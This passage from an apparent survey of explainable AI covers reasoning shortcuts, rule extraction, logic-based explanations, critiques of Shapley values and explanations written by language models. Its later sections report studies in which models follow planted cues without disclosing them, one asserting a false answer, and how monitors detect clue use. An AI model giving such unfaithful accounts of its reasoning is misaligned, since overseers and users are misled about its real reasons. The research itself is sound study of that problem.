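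Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its developers train it only on when to stop. Since both conditions lead to the same action, the network may learn a "red light" symbol that also responds to pedestrians. The car would then stop correctly for a pedestrian but display the explanation that the light is red. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

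The lending rule has the same weakness because it treats a clean payment record and savings alike. Suppose a bank trains a network to read I, P and S from bank statements, applies the rule "I and (P or S)" to the result, and corrects the network only when the final decision is wrong. A network that swaps P and S gets every decision right. But an applicant with a steady income, missed payments and good savings gets her loan with the explanation "because of your clean payment record". If the bank later tightens the rule to "I and S", the system will refuse her and approve people who have no savings.

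No test of the decisions under the old rule could have exposed this. Marconato and colleagues show that changing the architecture is not enough to prevent it. Whether a shortcut is possible depends on the rule, the training examples, the functions the network can learn and the loss. Labelling the concepts themselves is effective but expensive. Training on a second task can also help. If the bank used the same network for a product that depended on savings alone, swapping the two inputs would cause errors there. Marconato and colleagues regard cheap and effective prevention as an open problem.

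Concept bottleneck models (see "Explaining hidden activity with human concepts") normally avoid this shortcut because they are trained on concept labels, though leakage can still change what a concept score contains.

The grounding problem affects outsiders differently depending on whether they can check what the symbols refer to. A loan applicant knows whether she has savings, so she will notice if the bank's screen is wrong. A patient may be able to follow every step of a rule for diagnosing a tumour, but he cannot check the one fact it depends on, which is whether a shadow on his scan is a tumour.

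### What the 2026 review found

Stan and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed research on symbolic explanation and deep networks from January 2017 to June 2025, and included 273 studies:

| Family | Studies | From 2020 to 2022 | From 2023 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 79 | 37 | 35 |
| Injection | 71 | 18 | 42 |
| Hybrid | 123 | 46 | 69 |

Rule extraction levelled off while the other two families of methods grew, although the last period is six months shorter. Researchers have shifted from explaining trained networks to building models meant to be explainable from the start.

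These counts are incomplete because the search covered only highly ranked journals and conferences in English, and it could miss papers that used different vocabulary. Reviewers and other experts supplied 11 of the 273 studies. An earlier review, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), counted 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods.

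Stan and colleagues report that studies with human participants are scarce, which is their most important finding for outsiders. In their introduction, they write that symbolic explanations align more closely with human reasoning than scores for pixels or features do. That may well be true, but the researchers whose work they reviewed mostly assumed it. Later, they write more carefully that symbolic form does not guarantee comprehensibility, which depends on a rule's size, logical form and presentation. They cite one study in which the logical form of an explanation affected how well people could interpret it, and another in which links to familiar concepts made extracted explanations easier to understand.

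The rules "I and P, or I and S" and "I and (P or S)" are logically identical, but a hurried reader may find one easier than the other. Most papers on rule extraction would report the same fidelity for both without testing which is easier to understand. The section "What experiments show about who understands" covers the main exceptions, which are trials of inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules directly from examples.

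### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that any explanation of a black box model must be wrong in some cases. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If an explanation, such as a short rule, matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. When an explanation is right 90% of the time, its readers cannot tell which cases are in the other 10%. Rudin concludes that for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, developers should use a model that people can read in the first place.

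This criticism is convincing for surrogates such as TREPAN's trees, but it does not apply to every explanation. A partial explanation, such as "If you had had savings, the bank would have approved your loan", is not equivalent to the model but can still be exactly true of it.

The rest of Rudin's case depends on accuracy, because a hospital would hesitate to use a readable model that missed more cancers. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that complicated and simple models often perform about equally well on properly prepared data with meaningful columns. She expects this because many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and a large collection of them probably includes a simple one.

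Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. A readable model with three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately. A defendant could see which rule applied to him and check whether the court had counted his offences correctly. He could also object to the use of his sex, which is hard to do when the score is secret.

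Ciatto and colleagues take the opposite view of accuracy. They cite experts who observed that performance tends to fall as interpretability rises, and they treat this trade-off as a fact that developers have to work around. They add that even decision trees and linear models, which are usually considered readable, become harder to read as the problem grows. A tree with 155 questions, for example, is too large to be interpretable in practice.

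Craven and Shavlik's results seem to support them, since the networks were more accurate than the directly learned trees on all four datasets, by 13.5 percentage points on heart disease. But TREPAN's trees were also readable, with no more than 15 questions each, and were only 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks. So on heart disease, most of the gap came from how C4.5 learned its tree, and only a small part from the limits of trees. A hospital could have discarded the network and used TREPAN's tree to make the predictions, and the tree's fidelity to the network would no longer have mattered.

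The datasets are from the 1990s and small (the heart data has only 303 patients), and both kinds of model have improved since. The comparison still shows why it is hard to measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. When a readable model does worse, an equally accurate readable model may not exist, or nobody may have found it. Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take considerable computing power and expert effort. The remaining loss may also matter, since a drop of 2.7 percentage points means 27 more errors per thousand patients, and a patient might reasonably care more about getting a correct diagnosis than about being able to read the model.

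In 2026, Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data, which most credit, insurance and bail decisions use. Stan and colleagues' finding that compact rules often match networks closely on such data supports her, perhaps more than they intended. If a bank can show a regulator a short rule list that matches its network in 99% of cases, it should have to explain what the network adds in the other 1% that justifies keeping it. Sometimes it will have a good answer, for example in fraud detection, where rare patterns matter and a small gain in accuracy can be valuable. But the bank should have to show this by seriously trying to build a readable model on its own data, rather than assuming that the more complicated model is better.

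Images are different because a single pixel means nothing to a reader, so even an accurate short rule about pixels would be useless. A readable image model needs concepts, which in practice a neural network has to detect. The loss of accuracy can then be small. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network on knee X-rays and slightly worse on birds. Stan and colleagues report that hybrids often match neural systems on artificial tests such as pictures of solids, though some still score a few points lower on real data. But only the last part of such a model is readable, and the grounding problem affects the rest.

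On open-ended language tasks, such as translating a contract or answering a customer's letter, no rule list or small tree can perform nearly as well as a large language model, so a bank that wants these abilities has to accept an opaque model. It can still limit what that model decides. The model could read an applicant's documents and fill in three fields for income, payment record and savings, and a published rule could make the decision from those fields. The applicant would not know how the model had read her documents, but she could correct the fields and apply the rule herself.

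## Logical reasons that are proved sufficient

Rudin objects that readers of an approximate explanation cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. Logic-based methods remove that doubt by explaining only one decision at a time and using a program to prove that the explanation has no exceptions.

### Two kinds of minimal set

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the output. A set is minimal if removing any member would make it lose this property, so one decision can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

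Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, state the two conditions in logic. With v for the actual input, x for any possible input and f for the model, they are:

X is sufficient: ∀x [ (x_i = v_i for every i in X) → f(x) = f(v) ]

Y can alter the output: ∃x [ (x_i = v_i for every i outside Y) and f(x) ≠ f(v) ]

An abductive explanation is a set X that meets the first condition and has no smaller subset that does. A contrastive explanation is the same for Y and the second condition. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), we can check every set by hand:

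| Set | Keep these values, free the others | Keep the others, free these |
|---|---|---|
| {I} | network refuses (1,0,0) | network refuses (0,1,1): **contrastive** |
| {P} | network refuses (0,1,0) | always approves |
| {S} | network refuses (0,0,1) | always approves |
| {I,P} | always approves: **abductive** | can alter the output, but so can {I} |
| {I,S} | always approves: **abductive** | can alter the output, but so can {I} |
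| {P,S} | network refuses (0,1,1) | network refuses (1,0,0): **contrastive** |

The full set {I,P,S} also guarantees approval, but it isn't minimal. For this applicant, steady income was enough when combined with either a clean payment record or savings. She would have risked refusal if she had lost her income, or if she had lost both her clean payment record and her savings. A search for the nearest counterfactual would return only the loss of income, since that takes one change and the alternative takes two.

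Each abductive set shares an input with each contrastive set. {I,P} shares I with {I} and P with {P,S}, while {I,S} shares I with {I} and S with {P,S}. If a sufficient set had nothing in common with {P,S}, fixing it would leave P and S free, and changing them can alter the decision, so the set would not be sufficient. Conversely, any set that shares an input with every contrastive set is sufficient. If it weren't, some change to the inputs outside it would alter the output, and those inputs would have to include a contrastive set that shares nothing with it. So the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share an input with every contrastive one, and vice versa. A program that has found all the sets of one kind can derive the other kind without querying the network again.

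The second bank also lends to (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). For this applicant, its sufficient sets are {I} and {P,S} and its contrastive sets are {I,P} and {I,S}, the reverse of the first bank's.

### How this differs from a rule list, a tree or LIME

We can read {I,P} as the rule "if steady income and no missed payments, approve". Unlike a rule from TREPAN, it is true of the network in every case it covers, but it covers only two of the eight applicants and doesn't apply to (1,0,1). LIME's coefficients for the same applicant, such as (8/9, 2/9, 2/9), don't guarantee any decision. Anchors, a later method by LIME's creators, produces if-then rules, but it works from samples, and Marques-Silva and Huang point out that its rules may be unsound.

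Abductive explanations can help even when a model is readable. The decision tree for the loan network tests income, then the payment record, then savings if the record is bad. For (1,0,1), the path to approval includes steady income, missed payments and savings, as if the missed payments were part of the reason. The abductive explanation is {I,S}, which leaves out the unnecessary condition on the payment record. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) cites results showing that the number of such unnecessary conditions can grow without limit as the number of inputs grows.

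### Freeing one input at a time

Checking every set is hopeless for larger networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, gave a procedure that needs only about one query per input:

1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask a solver whether any values of the free inputs would change the output.
3. If none would, leave the input free. Otherwise fix it again.
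4. Repeat with the next input. The inputs that are still fixed at the end are an abductive explanation.

For (1,1,1), freeing income allows (0,1,1), which the network refuses, so we fix income again. Freeing the payment record allows only (1,0,1), which the network approves, so it stays free. Freeing savings as well allows (1,0,0), which the network refuses, so we fix savings again, and the result is {I,S}. If we had tried savings before the payment record, the result would have been {I,P}, so the order of the queries determines which reason the applicant receives.

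The example also shows why a program can't test each input separately and then discard every input it found unnecessary. It can drop either the payment record or the savings, but not both.

The solver has to prove its answer without trying every input. Suppose income and the payment record are fixed at 1, and savings can be anything from 0 to 1. The total 2I + P + S then lies between 3 and 4, so A lies between 1 and 2, and B between 0 and 1. Subtracting one range from the other shows only that the output is between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the answer. But both neurons are active over the whole range, so the output is (total − 2) − (total − 3), which is always 1. When a neuron could be either active or inactive, an exact solver considers the two cases separately, so twenty undecided neurons can mean more than a million cases.

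Finding the explanation with the fewest inputs is harder still. For general networks it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), so it would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly.

### The case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. They use this definition to criticize SHAP.

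The loan network shows the conflict. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the only abductive explanation is {P,S}, because anyone with missed payments and no savings is refused whatever their income, so income is irrelevant. Yet if we average over missing inputs, as SHAP does, the Shapley values are 5/24 for income and −7/24 for each of the others. Income's score is substantial, though here it is still the smallest in magnitude.

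It can also rank first. A follow-up by the same pair, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), contains a model with two yes/no inputs and a numerical output:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The case to explain is (1,1), with output 3. The output is 3 whenever the first input is 1, so the first input is the whole abductive explanation and the second is irrelevant. The Shapley values depend on four average outputs: 2.5 with neither input known, 3 with only the first known, 3.5 with only the second known, and 3 with both known. If we learn the first input first, it adds 0.5 to the average and the second adds nothing. If we learn the second input first, it adds 1 and the first then subtracts 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, the first input scores 0, although it determines the output here, and the irrelevant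 second input scores 0.5.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, the 2024 journal version of the original report, gives a similar example in which a model predicts how many activities a college's students join. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status gets a score of 0, the city about 0.08 and science −0.5. If we lower the predictions for arts students without honours from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status becomes the top-ranked feature, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

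Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant yes/no function of four inputs. For 61.72% of them, an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one in at least one of the function's sixteen cases. Across all functions, their table shows this happening in 105,184 of 1,048,544 cases, or about 10%. An irrelevant input ranked first outright in fewer than 0.2% of cases. These functions are not trained models, so the counts prove that the problem is real but don't show how often a bank would encounter it.

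### Two questions, one word

The best reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that "importance" covers several notions, which address different scientific questions rather than estimate the same quantity. For example, an input may have no effect on a model's output near one case but still affect it elsewhere.

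That describes the counterexamples well. Income could not have got the applicant (1,0,0) approved, but it set her apart from the average applicant in a way that usually helps. She might want to know both facts. In the two-input model, the second input changes the output from 0 to 4 when the first input is 0, and Shapley values are meant to reflect such differences.

Marques-Silva and Huang respond that advocates of Shapley values promised more. They quote a 2010 paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The axiom behind this claim concerns inputs that never make a difference to any group of inputs, so the counterexamples don't violate it. But they do contradict the claim's everyday meaning, which is how a loan officer would understand a chart headed "feature importance". The criticism therefore leaves the mathematics of SHAP intact but shows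 that SHAP can't be relied on to explain what settled a particular decision.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* proposes a fix that keeps the Shapley formula but gives a group of inputs a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if not. Irrelevant inputs then always score 0. For (1,0,0), income gets 0 and the other two inputs get 1/2 each. For (1,1,1), the scores are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the same as ordinary Shapley values with missing inputs set to zero.

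In tests on eleven datasets, the paper reports essentially no correlation between the corrected rankings and SHAP's. That claim is too strong, because the overlap between their top features, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged on average from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0.00 on handwritten digits. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of model, so no score that respects relevance, including the corrected one, can be computed quickly in general.

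### How large a network, and how long a reason

For image networks, researchers usually prove a weaker result, letting the free pixels vary only slightly from their actual brightness. The explanation then guarantees the output only for images close to the original. With this restriction, researchers can use existing tools that verify whether small disturbances can change a network's output.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed up the search by calculating cautious bounds on how much whole batches of pixels could matter together, which lets them free many at once. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse work from one query to the next. They also keep a pixel free if the verifier runs out of time on it, and label it "unknown". Their averages show what was feasible by 2026:

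| Network and images | Largest change to a free input (full range = 1) | Inputs in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits (Boumazouza and colleagues) | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
| ResNet-2B, colour photographs (Boumazouza and colleagues) | 0.008 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |
| CNN-7, handwritten digits (De Palma and colleagues) | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
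| CNN-7, colour photographs (De Palma and colleagues) | 0.063 | 733 | 109 minutes |

CNN-7 is the largest of these networks, with about 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters. Its results are averages over only three images per dataset. Of the 457 pixels for digits, 249 were unknown. Computing explanations under the older definition, which counts every timeout as part of the explanation, took about four hours per digit and settled none of the 452 pixels. On ResNet-2B, exact methods ran out of time or memory. Boumazouza and colleagues also report that their full pipeline freed only 241 pixels on average, which would leave 783 in the explanation.

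*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) acknowledges that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. One way around this is to use a simpler network. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one per input. For these models, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, and each query concerns a small network. This supports Rudin's advice to build models with explanation in mind.

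### Impossible applicants and weaker guarantees

The full definition covers every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. Suppose that everyone with a steady income also had a clean record or savings. Among real applicants, a steady income would then be enough to guarantee the decision, but the solver would still add a second input because of the combination (1,0,0), which no applicant has. The guarantee would still be correct, but the explanation would be longer than necessary.

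A program can instead check only a sample of cases, such as the training data. This is fast, and it would give {I} in the example above. But if applicants with (1,0,0) did exist and were missing from the sample, {I} would be wrong for them.

Probabilistic explanations accept some exceptions openly. They require only that

Pr( f(x) = f(v) | x_i = v_i for every i in X ) ≥ δ

for a chosen threshold δ. If all eight applicants are equally likely, fixing income at 1 gives a 3/4 chance of approval, so {I} explains the approval of (1,1,1) at δ = 0.7. At 0.93, a threshold that *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses in an example, we are back to two inputs.

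Probability also makes the search harder. Fixing an extra input never breaks a strict guarantee, but it can lower a probability. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the chance of refusal is 5/8 with nothing fixed and 1/4 with income fixed. Removing inputs one at a time may therefore miss a smaller set that works. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) studies a weaker target, sets that stop working if any single input is removed.

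### Who can use a certified list of pixels?

Any applicant can understand the explanation "Your steady income and clean payment record were enough, whatever your savings." She can check both facts and doesn't need to know how the solver works, but she has to trust whoever ran it. For a short form with named fields, this may be the best local explanation available, because it is readable and exactly true of the network's decisions.

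A list of 457 pixels guarantees that the other 327 can each change by up to a quarter of the brightness range without changing the network's answer. An engineer testing a camera system may find that useful. Someone who wants to know why the network read a digit as a 4 learns almost nothing, because the list doesn't identify strokes or gaps, and a different order of queries might have produced a different list.

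Boumazouza and colleagues write that size is the only metric left for comparing such explanations, since the verifier already guarantees fidelity. Size is a reasonable metric for comparing algorithms, but shortening a list from 160 pixels to 114 doesn't make it readable. De Palma and colleagues call one of their own standard explanations too coarse to give meaningful insight. They find the pixels with confirmed counterexamples more informative, because in their example these pixels suggest how one digit could turn into another. Neither team tested its explanations on people.

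Applying the logic to named concepts instead of pixels would be more promising for non-experts. In Koh and colleagues' model for knee X-rays, a small network grades arthritis from ten clinical concepts, and a solver could probably handle a network of that size. The solver might prove that two of the concept scores were enough to determine the grade, whatever the other eight were. A doctor could understand that result, but the proof would take the concept scores as given, so it could not show whether the X-ray contained bone spurs.

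## Explanations written by language models

A solver can certify a list of pixels as an explanation, but someone still has to put it into words. Language models can write explanations of almost anything, including their own answers, that a loan officer can follow without training.

### Three texts that look alike

Suppose a bank asks a language model, instead of the loan network, to decide on the applicant (1,1,1). The model might first write, "She has a steady income and a clean record, so the bank should approve her." Researchers call such visible reasoning a chain of thought. A language model computes each token from all the text before it, so this sentence becomes part of the input to the decision and can influence it. But the input also includes the application itself, so the model may ignore the sentence or use information the sentence leaves out.

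The bank could instead ask for the decision first and the reason afterwards. The model might write the same sentence, but this self-explanation could not have influenced the decision, because it was written later. The same network produced both texts from the same application, and its input already included the decision when it wrote the reason. The reason may therefore fit the decision without describing how the network reached it.

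The bank could instead keep the loan network and give its Shapley values, (11/24, 1/12, 1/12), to a language model, which might write, "Steady income contributed most to this approval, and the clean record and savings contributed a little." The language model took no part in the decision and is translating these three numbers, which are all it has to work from.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It had probably learned this explanation from human writing, since people explain addition this way. Like the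 rule "I and (P or S)" for the loan network, the explanation correctly predicts the model's answers but doesn't describe the steps that produce them.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* to argue that visible reasoning should not be treated as an explanation without further checks. In this case, however, the account of carrying came after the answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, even if it doesn't record every internal step. They also require the reasoning to be sound, which is odd, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include its errors.

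Many researchers trust a chain of thought without checking it. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and 21.7% relied on the text as an account of how the model works, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Planting a cue

Nobody has a complete record of a large model's real reasons, so researchers supply one themselves. They add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects:

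1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning describes the cue's effect. Repeating the cue is not enough.

One question was which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without the cue, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. With the cue, a professor who favoured the Hohokam, two responses gave the Hohokam as the answer. In one, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor. In the other, it falsely stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and did not disclose the professor's influence.

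Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing before they answer, with ordinary language models. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the reasoning described the cue's effect:

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
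| A black square beside the indicated option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer attributed to the model itself | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", every model scored near zero. Overall, reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones, but for most cues they still left out the cue's effect more than half the time.

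Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference. Developers often train ordinary models with a second model that scores the whole response, and a confident false argument may score better than an admission of deference. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the scorer, it gave the unfaithful responses higher scores. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the developers' own scorers.

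The test covers only one kind of omission, so a model that mentions the professor may still leave out other influences. Failing the test does show that the model's written reasoning is incomplete.

### Newer tests and an unstable yardstick

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size did not predict this share well. The share was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key and 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

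Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words that point to the hint. The reasoning contained them in about 87.5% of cases and the answer in about 28.6%, so someone who reads only the answer usually sees no sign of the hint. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because final answers are short and the prompt didn't ask for a list of influences.

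These percentages depend heavily on the judge. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for some of the difference. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning and concluded that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a LessWrong post about experiments by Redwood Research's automated research system, reports that an older Claude model judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to be much less faithful than a newer one did. The older model's figure was close to Chen and colleagues'.

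The post covers thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All of them still followed some wrong hints. They disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models rarely disclosed the hints they followed, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. Many of the newest closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so their results are not directly comparable with those of older models. A summary can also omit an influence that the full reasoning mentioned.

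In daily use, the influences on a model's answer are less obvious than a professor's opinion. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, for example on politics, and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 mentioned it less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them mention it more often.

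### Training models to disclose more

Training can improve faithfulness. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what it would answer if the cue were absent. They rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction, and had the first model rewrite reasoning that failed so that it stated the cue's influence. This raised the score for detecting the cue's influence by 35 points. On more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, prediction improved by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an option, so a model that has learned to disclose the effect of "the professor thinks it is B" may still omit the effect of "the professor doubts that it is B".

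Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, rewarded reasoning that the answer depends on. Earlier rewards deleted or corrupted steps, which also changes the information available. Yu and colleagues shuffle the steps instead:

F = ℓ(s) − average of ℓ(shuffled s)

Here, s is the written reasoning and ℓ is the average per-token log-probability of the model's original answer given that reasoning. A large F means the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. With this reward, a small Gemma model acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answers, against 20.2% for the best alternative reward.

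*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such methods optimise proxies for faithfulness, and that improving one measure may not improve others. Hase and Potts's two results are an example.

### When the model needs the written steps

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that visible reasoning is best seen as a scratchpad. A model can use a clue such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the clue to appear in the text. If using the clue takes several steps, the model has to write them out, where others can read them.

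METR gave three models maths problems they could not solve, together with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email that set a brainteaser and said to add 4 to its solution. Among 21,272 responses to clues the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate detector, given the problem and the response but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions.

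The near-perfect result relies on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. When the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", for example, a response counts as faithful if it correctly works out 23, even if it says the numbers came from a dream. This is enough for a developer who wants to catch a model cheating, but a refused loan applicant given such an explanation would see the correct calculation and be misled about where its numbers came from.

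*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) measured how much the written steps matter by planting an error in a correct solution and making the model continue from there. A Gemma model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy school maths, where it usually ignored the error without comment, and in 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The two sets contained different kinds of error, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu matched them. They conclude that reasoning on easy tasks tells a monitor nothing. That goes too far, since METR's detector caught about 99% of even the simplest clues, perhaps because a response that never solves the problem looks suspicious.

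Still, both studies suggest that a model's written reasoning is most closely tied to its answer when the task is too hard to do without it. A current model can easily decide on a loan from three yes/no fields, so the bank's customers might receive fluent reasoning in a case where the model least needed it.

### Checking a self-explanation

Anyone can test some of the claims in a self-explanation, even though it can't work as a scratchpad. If the model writes, "Without a steady income, the answer would have been refusal," the loan officer can resubmit the application without the income to see whether the model refuses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to ten open-weight models. The test requires no mathematics, but it checks only the change that the model mentioned.

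A broader test asks whether the explanation helps someone predict answers to related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls the improvement simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This is the same subtraction as the explanatory effect, E_ex, except that other language models make the predictions, and even the models that don't get the explanation see the original answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people. Self-explanations made their predictions more accurate and raised their confidence, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it misdescribes the steps, as the story about carrying the one does.

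### Translating charts into sentences

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that a translation is right only if the chart is faithful to the model and the text is faithful to the chart.

Developers have improved the text of these explanations. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) supplies the SHAP and LIME results as structured data, so the language model cannot misread a picture of them. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical summaries covered features carrying 94.2% of the total SHAP score, and that they did far better than the raw scores on criteria meant to reflect human judgement. But the coverage figure compares the summaries with the SHAP scores, so even an accurate summary will mislead if the scores do.

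Truss and colleagues studied readers. They recruited 128 people online, none with a doctorate, and showed them seven charts, including SHAP and LIME plots and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each person saw every chart twice, once with only a short description of the setting and once with an added explanation by GPT-5.6. Half of the comparison was therefore always the same chart. After each viewing, people rated two statements from 1 to 5:

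| Measure | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding ("I understand how the model works") | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Perceived trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |
| Tested understanding | not measured | not measured |

Both increases were statistically significant. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, most for the circuit board, and people who seldom used XAI tools gained more. An earlier run with 63 people and GPT-4o gave similar results. However, 59% of the main sample said they used XAI tools at least weekly, so they either were unusual outsiders or had misunderstood the question.

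The rise in trust is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and it wrote in its text about the circuit board that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That sentence could increase a reader's trust even if the reader learned nothing from the heatmap. Truss and colleagues also acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding, and recommend testing comprehension and error detection in future work. A useful control would pair some charts with equally fluent but wrong explanations, to test whether the ratings measure fluency.

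There is some evidence that people learn from these explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which general users who read stories based on SHAP scores tended to do much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning than those who saw the raw scores. Users also found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases. The section "What experiments show about who understands" covers a trial in which language models explained learned logic programs.

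Ordinary language helps people who cannot read a SHAP plot, but it does not make an explanation true. The applicant (1,1,1) can have identical Shapley values at the loan network's bank and at the second bank, which also lends to people with only a steady income. A language model given those values could describe them clearly and accurately, but it would have no basis for writing a different explanation for each bank. An applicant who read that income mattered most might reasonably infer that income alone would have been enough, which is false at the first bank.

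## What experiments show about who understands

Only a test on people can reveal whether readers draw false conclusions from a clear and accurate explanation, and researchers seldom run one.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 XAI papers from the Scopus database. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" and found that 128 of them, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people.

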